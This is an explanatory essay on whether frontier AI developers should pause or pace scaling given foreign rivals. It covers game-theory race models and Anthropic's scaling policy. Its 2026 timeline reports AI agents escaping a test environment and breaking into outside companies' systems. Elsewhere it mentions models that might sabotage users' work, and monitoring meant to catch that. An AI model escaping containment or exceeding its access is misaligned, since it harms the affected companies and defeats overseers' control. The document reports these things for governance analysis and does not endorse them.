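# Foreign AI competition and the decision to keep scaling despite risk

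## The choice facing a developer whose foreign rivals are close behind

A few companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known of these frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) are American or American-owned, and their nearest foreign competitors are Chinese. Frontier developers improve their models mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and better training methods. People inside the companies have warned with growing force that scaling may produce models nobody can control. Foreign competition makes it harder to hold back, because a company that stops or slows down cannot be sure that its foreign rivals will do the same.

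In rough outline, a developer facing this choice has evidence that its next model may be dangerous. The model may have a dangerous capability, an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research. It may also show signs of misalignment, the pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. The developer has safeguards against harm and misuse, such as access limits, filters, monitoring and protection against theft, but it has not shown that they work on a model this strong. Meanwhile, a foreign developer is some months behind. The leader's lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A Politico report of June 2026, which Currier (2026) reproduces, put the American lead over China in the newest models at six to twelve months at most.

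In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Part of the concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, though people still chose which problems to work on. As AI does more of this work, a lead of a few months may become more valuable, and developers have less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

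### Four options

The developer can keep scaling. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, since other people's AI will threaten computer systems and perhaps public health. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Anthropic reasoned similarly in April 2026, when it gave large software companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Keeping a model in-house prevents misuse by customers but does much less to address misalignment. One of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment that summer was an internal research prototype. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and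 Meta* that OpenAI had never intended to release it.

The developer can deliberately slow the growth of its models' capabilities without stopping it, which is now usually called pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says explicitly that companies would keep training models under pacing, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. On this view, an indefinite halt is impractical, and the best hope is to slow development while safeguards are put in place. Pacing has no obvious unit of measurement, so an inspector inside a company could see that a training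 run had stopped, but would find it harder to tell whether the company was moving more slowly than it otherwise would have.

A developer can pause alone, halting the training or deployment of more capable models for a set time or until a condition is met. Short pauses have already happened. After the summer's incident, OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development for a time, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI has also pledged to pause if it reaches "critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed that line, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The dispute is therefore over pauses long enough to use up the developer's lead. Anthropic judges that one lab could begin a pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several labs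 pausing together. Another company would become the front-runner, and the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing would still not take place.

Another option is to pause only if rivals do. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. An agreement among American companies alone would still face a legal obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust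 scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where cooperation is plainly beneficial.

The means to carry out and verify a joint pause do not exist yet, so a developer that chooses the conditional pause keeps scaling for now. To outsiders, it looks much like a developer that never meant to stop. Any visible difference would be in how much it does to help create those means.

### One company or one country

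Unilateral restraint is a pause or slowdown, by one company or by all of a country's developers, with no assurance that others will follow. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would gain first and the American lead over China might hardly change, whereas if every American developer stopped, foreign developers would gain first. Rivalry with China is therefore a direct argument against restraint by the United States. It is an argument against restraint by a single company only to the extent that the American lead depends on that company or other American companies would also stop.

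People often have in mind only the race between countries or only the race between companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about the country when he said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. On the same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a decision to leave the company and blamed a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

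A company can withhold only its own work, whereas a government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction and so remove the pressure from domestic rivals. The US government has already intervened quickly. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both measures concerned access to finished models, which is easier to control than training.

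Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Martin liken the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The comparison fits only if a developer gains by pressing on. The Future of Life Institute, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), argued that nobody "wins" by developing systems that are unpredictable and may be uncontrollable. If so, a rival's recklessness is alarming but gives a developer little reason to do the same. The comparison fits much better where the main danger is misuse or foreign domination.

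### Three ways a foreign model can matter

Withholding a model does little to prevent harms that a foreign model already makes possible. For example, if a foreign model can find and exploit software flaws as well as the developer's next model could, attackers can use the foreign model instead. This reasoning applies most strongly to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, alter and strip of safeguards because their parameters are public.

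Marginal risk is how much one developer's model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Aggregate risk is the total chance of catastrophe from all developers' systems together. A dangerous foreign model can lower the marginal risk of an American one while raising the aggregate risk, but it lowers the marginal risk only for the particular harm that it makes possible. A Chinese model that is good at hacking does not help anyone make biological weapons, and it does not affect whether the American developer can control its own system.

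A foreign model may also overtake the leader, which raises more worry about states than about criminals. Willison (2026) cites Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones, and Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Overtaking is a forecast, and it requires more than a shrinking gap. Some followers rely on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can narrow a gap with relatively few resources, but a developer that draws level has no stronger model to learn from. A follower that is catching up fast may therefore be about to pass the leader, or it may depend on the leader.

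A foreign model can also take customers and revenue from a developer if it is good enough and cheap, even if it is neither dangerous nor the best. This is a commercial harm, but it becomes a safety problem if a careful developer can no longer afford the computing power to stay at the frontier and leaves it to less careful ones. Investors add to the pressure. Martin noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that safety concerns would delay its offering. AI stocks fell in the days after the companies' leaders called for restraint.

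Each of these worries supports a different course of action. A developer that fears being overtaken can keep training and release nothing. If attackers already have a capable foreign model, the developer has good reason to give defenders better tools, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but less reason to sell those tools to the general public. Only the worry about losing customers is a reason to sell the new model widely.

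### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories in March 2023, was the best-known early call to stop. It asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The Institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This is true only if the lead is longer than six months, which is no longer guaranteed given the Politico estimate of 2026.

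More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives could not stop because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Amodei has since also argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He thinks the models of 2026 are strong enough to be worth studying.

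The question returned in earnest in 2026:

- **April 7.** Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that such abilities would soon spread. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, confirmed a step up over earlier models.
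- **June 4.** Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated means of pausing. A commentary from Shanghai, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier.
- **July.** Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones, Axios reported. Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models.
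- **July 21.** OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of outside companies. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.
- **July 28.** More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support international work on tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Every company and every country, they wrote, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is under pressure not to do so alone.
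- **September 12.** Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support for a slowdown or stricter safety standards within about a day. In China, a commentary on the business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), described the proposal as a trap that would turn American industry standards into international rules and limit China's room to catch up.

People who agree on most of this history still draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think a careful developer that stops alone makes the world less safe, because less careful ones take its place. Others, including Bessent, make keeping the American lead over China the top priority. A third group would use part of that lead to slow down while it lasts. Others think the danger is great enough that developers, or the United States, should stop first and then seek an agreement. Some critics think the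 foreign rival is mostly an excuse, and that developers keep scaling because of money and competition at home.

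## How a rival's progress changes the risk calculation

A short formula captures much of this disagreement. Suppose that a leading developer and a foreign follower are both approaching a level of capability at which a badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe, and that whoever reaches it first determines what happens. Let *a* be the chance that the leader gets there first, *pL* the chance of catastrophe if it does, and *pF* the chance of catastrophe if the follower does. The total risk is *a* × *pL* + (1 − *a*) × *pF*, which is the same as

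total risk = *pF* − *a*(*pF* − *pL*)

The world faces the follower's level of risk, reduced to account for the chance that a safer leader arrives first. The follower's progress affects this risk through *a*, and the reduction shrinks as the follower gets closer.

A pause by the leader changes two of these numbers. It gives the leader time to work on safeguards and alignment, which lowers *pL* to *pL′*. It also gives the follower time to catch up, which lowers *a* to *a′*. If *pF* stays the same, the pause reduces the total risk only if

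*a′*(*pF* − *pL′*) > *a*(*pF* − *pL*)

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | *a* | *pL* | *pF* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Pause, and the leader probably still arrives first | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Pause, and the follower probably arrives first | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
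| The same pause, with a more careful follower | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The pause breaks even when *a′* is 0.45. It doubles the leader's safety advantage over the follower, from 0.10 to 0.20, so it reduces overall risk if the leader keeps more than half of its original chance of arriving first. If the follower had already been close enough that *a* was 0.5, the pause would have reduced risk as long as *a′* stayed above 0.25. A leader with a close rival therefore has a smaller chance of arriving first to lose, but a pause of the same length removes a larger share of that chance. How quickly *a* falls depends on the real size of the lead and on whether the follower slows down too, as it might if it relies on the leader's work.

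The difference between *pF* and *pL* matters just as much. If the leader and the follower are equally safe, the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever arrives first, and any pause that makes the leader safer reduces that risk. Formal work often assumes there is no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as one between two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate. The formula also applies to a company that pauses alone, but the developer most likely to overtake it may then be another American company, whose *pF* could be close to the pausing company's *pL*.

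Many people would regard a rival's victory as a serious loss even without a catastrophe. Let *D* be the harm from such a victory, as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, and add (1 − *a*)*D* to the total. The total is then 0.21 + 0.1*D* without a pause and 0.18 + 0.4*D* with the pause that lowers *a* to 0.6. The pause helps only if *D* is below 0.1, which means being unwilling to accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to stop the rival from winning safely. (Counting *D* only when the rival wins without a catastrophe raises the threshold to about 0.14.) In the last row of the table, the threshold is only 0.04. Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead implies a very large *D*, which would make almost no pause worthwhile if it caused the leader to lose ground.

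### Risks that add up

In the formula, the race ends when one competitor wins. That may be roughly right for the risk of losing control of a system powerful enough to stop any rival from catching up, but it is wrong for most misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs a capable model, but it does not have to come from the first developer to build one.

For misuse, it makes more sense to combine the risks from each developer's model, because the leader doesn't remove the follower's risk by arriving first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's model has a 0.10 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the follower's has a 0.20 chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28.

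The leader's absolute risk, the risk its model poses on its own, is 0.10 in this example. Its marginal risk, the amount its model adds to the total, is 0.08, because the total is 0.28 with the model and 0.20 without it. If the follower then releases a much more dangerous model, with a risk of 0.50, the total rises to 0.55. The leader's absolute risk is still 0.10, but its marginal risk falls to 0.05. If both models would help the same attackers do the same thing, the leader's marginal risk could be zero.

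Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer would achieve by withholding a model, but it works badly as a rule for all developers. If five developers have interchangeable models, any one of which creates the same 10% chance of catastrophe, each developer can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero. The total risk is still 10%, and it falls only if all five withhold their models. A rule based on absolute risk avoids this problem, but it can require a developer to withhold a useful model when attackers already have an equivalent one.

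Misalignment risks from the two countries can also add up, because the country that loses the race may still build its own system afterwards and lose control of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possibilities that its model of a two-country race leaves out. Where this is possible, the single-winner formula understates the total risk and overstates what a leader achieves by winning.

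### How a close rival affects precautions

The formula also treats *pL* and *pF* as given, although developers choose how careful to be and may choose differently when a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the game on which much of the later work builds, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

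If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum, two teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60%, or 20% if enmity is halved.

More information raises the risk of disaster in this game. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ still at 2, the chance of disaster is zero when they know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. A team takes more risk when it learns it is weak, and both teams do when they learn they are nearly level. When both capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum. In the earlier formula, a follower that closes the gap both lowers *a* and raises *pL*.

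More competitors usually increase the risk, though not always. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can help, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. In this model too, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the danger. In large enough markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because letting a rival reach it would be worse.

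Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because competitors gain more by cutting corners. Openness about capabilities is harmful only when a race is highly decisive. Otherwise it reduces risk, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

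Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show what can happen when a country misjudges its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have taken this risky course if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts, because a country that knows it is far behind has less reason to race. An AI developer that overestimates a foreign rival may likewise take risks to win a race it is already leading.

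Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine a case where the total risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's precautions slow only itself, while the other side's carelessness can undo much of the benefit. In the version of the model where neither state knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum, giving both sides equal influence over the risk can halve each side's precautions.

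Most of this suggests that a narrowing gap is bad news. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), contains an important exception. In their game, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Only a state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risking disaster.

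If two rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard has a reasonable chance of success with what it already knows, the laggard gambles on deploying a system it doesn't fully understand. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, it waits while it is behind, and the risk rises as it catches up. The leader may also deploy early to stop a reckless laggard from deploying first. A company that keeps scaling because others are less careful follows similar reasoning.

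*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of the reckless laggard. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An idealised game cannot show how a government or a company would behave, but the result weakens the assumption that *pF* stays the same during a pause. If the follower is desperate because it is behind, letting it catch up could make it more careful, as in the last row of the table. But a pause could also bring a follower that has more or less given up back into the race.

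Stafford and colleagues warn that modest advances in safety research can increase the chance that the race ends in disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither side deploys anything while one is ahead, at least in the safest equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its choices alone.) Lowering the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk by leading both sides to deploy. Larger improvements still help, and even smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the rivals may be deploying their riskiest versions anyway.

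### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs enforcement, since each side would gain by breaking it. The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In that game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to press on if the other presses on, so an agreement needs only enough assurance for each side that the other is keeping to it.

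A LessWrong post of August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates the level of risk at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −*k*, and the winner's AI has a probability *q* of causing one. If a rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*) − *kq* and holding back is worth zero, so building becomes the worse choice once *q* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

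This threshold does not depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, because it covers only what a side would do if it were sure the other was holding back. In practice neither side will be sure, and then how bad losing would be matters a great deal. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that *q* is 20%, *k* is 9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will do so. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 71% confident. The game is still a stag hunt, but fear of the rival can make mutual restraint nearly as hard to achieve as in a prisoner's dilemma.

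The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Its author notes in a comment that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause one, then at high levels of risk each side would be better off pausing even if the other kept going. This seems to conflict with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that shared responsibility makes states less careful, but states in their game cannot drop out. When each competitor's AI adds to the total risk, a competitor has less reason to be careful while racing, but more reason not to race.

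Some academic authors also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this model to advocates of racing and disputes that racing is in a country's own interest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", which is much the same thing as a stag hunt. Both papers argue that racing endangers the countries that race.

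Roussel and colleagues show how the answer changes when one side is ahead. In their game, two countries each choose to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, with none. A country that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that capability largely decides who wins. For evenly matched countries, the paper's formulas then give these results:

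- Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the race is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

One country may instead have a lead large enough that it would win 88% of the time if both raced. In that case, both still race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than about 3.6 times as bad. In between, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, which it accepts because its own victory no longer carries any danger. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Unilateral restraint serves the leader's own interest here, but this result depends on a generous assumption about how much a pause achieves. Two of the paper's seven authors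 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

In all of these versions, each country chooses once. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, and two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study the effect of this. The players in their models are companies that care only about profit, though the economists think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In the first paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each company advances until it decides to stop for good. When the danger is low compared with the profits from further progress, a company continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues.

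If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both will stop by the time the extra profit from continuing against a rival that stands still no longer outweighs the danger. If they learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each company also thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, this happens in every equilibrium. Faster detection usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

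*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change speed at any time, which is closer to pacing than to a permanent halt. In the game, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible progress in capabilities. Danger arises when the most capable AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up. At low levels of danger, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria. At high levels, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never slowed down.

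In one of Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. That difference is enough to make a profit-maximising company race, but a company that cared even slightly about harm to others might decide differently. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies in their model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and that pacing, or keeping to the safe speed, would be easier to sustain if companies took wider losses into account. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because a company then gives up less growth by doing it.

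Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can keep its newest models in-house for some time can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, companies can then sustain pacing only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models. In a race between countries, this would reassure both sides only if Chinese developers also revealed their internal progress.

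## The case that one developer stopping alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that one developer stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

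Under the formula from the previous section, if the leader stops for good, its chance of arriving first falls from *a* to zero and the total risk rises by *a* × (*pF* − *pL*). With the invented numbers used there (0.9, 0.30 and 0.20), the increase is 0.09. If the developer that takes over is almost as careful, with a *pF* of 0.22, the increase is only 0.018. The argument therefore weakens as the difference in safety between the two developers shrinks.

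Proponents of this argument also think that *pF* depends on what the leader does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. A developer that drops out gives up this influence, and its rivals may become less careful. In the earlier example, where a pause cut the total risk from 0.21 to 0.18, a rise in *pF* from 0.30 to 0.375 would cancel the whole benefit.

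There is some evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents, and some companies have built biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. But OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model in September 2023, so Anthropic had this influence while it was behind. Amodei accepts that a company can drive the race to the top from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has at times been blunter about the need to lead, as when it commented after a 2026 White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei later agreed that the company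 could have handled this better.

The loss of safety research would be gradual. A developer that stopped training could still study its latest model, and its research would fall behind only as rivals' models began to behave in ways its own did not. Outside groups also study frontier models without building any, though they depend on developers for access.

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can use the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, none of them stops, and at least two are wrong. Amodei does limit the argument, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

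### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, around a promise to pause, though it reserved the right to revise the policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that Anthropic would need once its models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

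Later revisions loosened the details but kept the promise. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that its models were far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments, for improvements made after a model's main training, from three months to six. In May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month, and says it did so alone and at reasonable cost.

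Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved poor at showing whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, stronger models were available. Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that meeting RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights (the internal parameters a thief would need to run the model) was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

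A company with no competitors would still face some of these problems. Its tests would still be ambiguous, and it would still need a government's help to keep out the best-resourced spies. Under the 2023 promise, though, a safeguard that no company could build alone would have meant an indefinite pause. Because it has rivals, Anthropic can argue that such a pause would harm the public as well as the company. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

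### Company plans and industry recommendations

Since version 3.0, the policy has kept two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever other developers do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists are similar for the more familiar dangers. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects these to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee this. For models that could sabotage the work of the companies using them, Anthropic plans to report on the models' behaviour and on its own monitoring. It also expects to be able to argue strongly, as the industry standard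 requires, that these models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

The two lists differ most on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, have AI models search the logs for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, and have an outsider review its reports. The industry standard is much harder to meet. Under it, a developer should show that even a team backed by a leading state is not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The developer should show the same for malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. A company could do everything on Anthropic's own list without showing any of this.

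Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require a pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

### The three competitor scenarios

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the duty to delay. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one,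 so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to do | Effect of a close and secretive foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Keeps the clause from applying, or ends the delay |
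| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can | Keeps the clause from applying |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Little or none, and the foreign rival could itself be the competitor with the better safeguard |

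These clauses may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The determination may still satisfy the first half of the leading scenario, which covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but outsiders cannot tell because the filing names no model and gives no date. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is harder to satisfy while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also at the frontier.

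### What a foreign rival does to the clauses

Appendix A refers to competitors, not countries, so either OpenAI or DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, could release Anthropic from the duty that comes with being in the lead. As long as American companies are this close to each other, a Chinese rival has little effect on whether that duty applies. But if the American companies agreed to hold back together, or a law made them, a Chinese developer close behind could be the only reason the duty did not apply.

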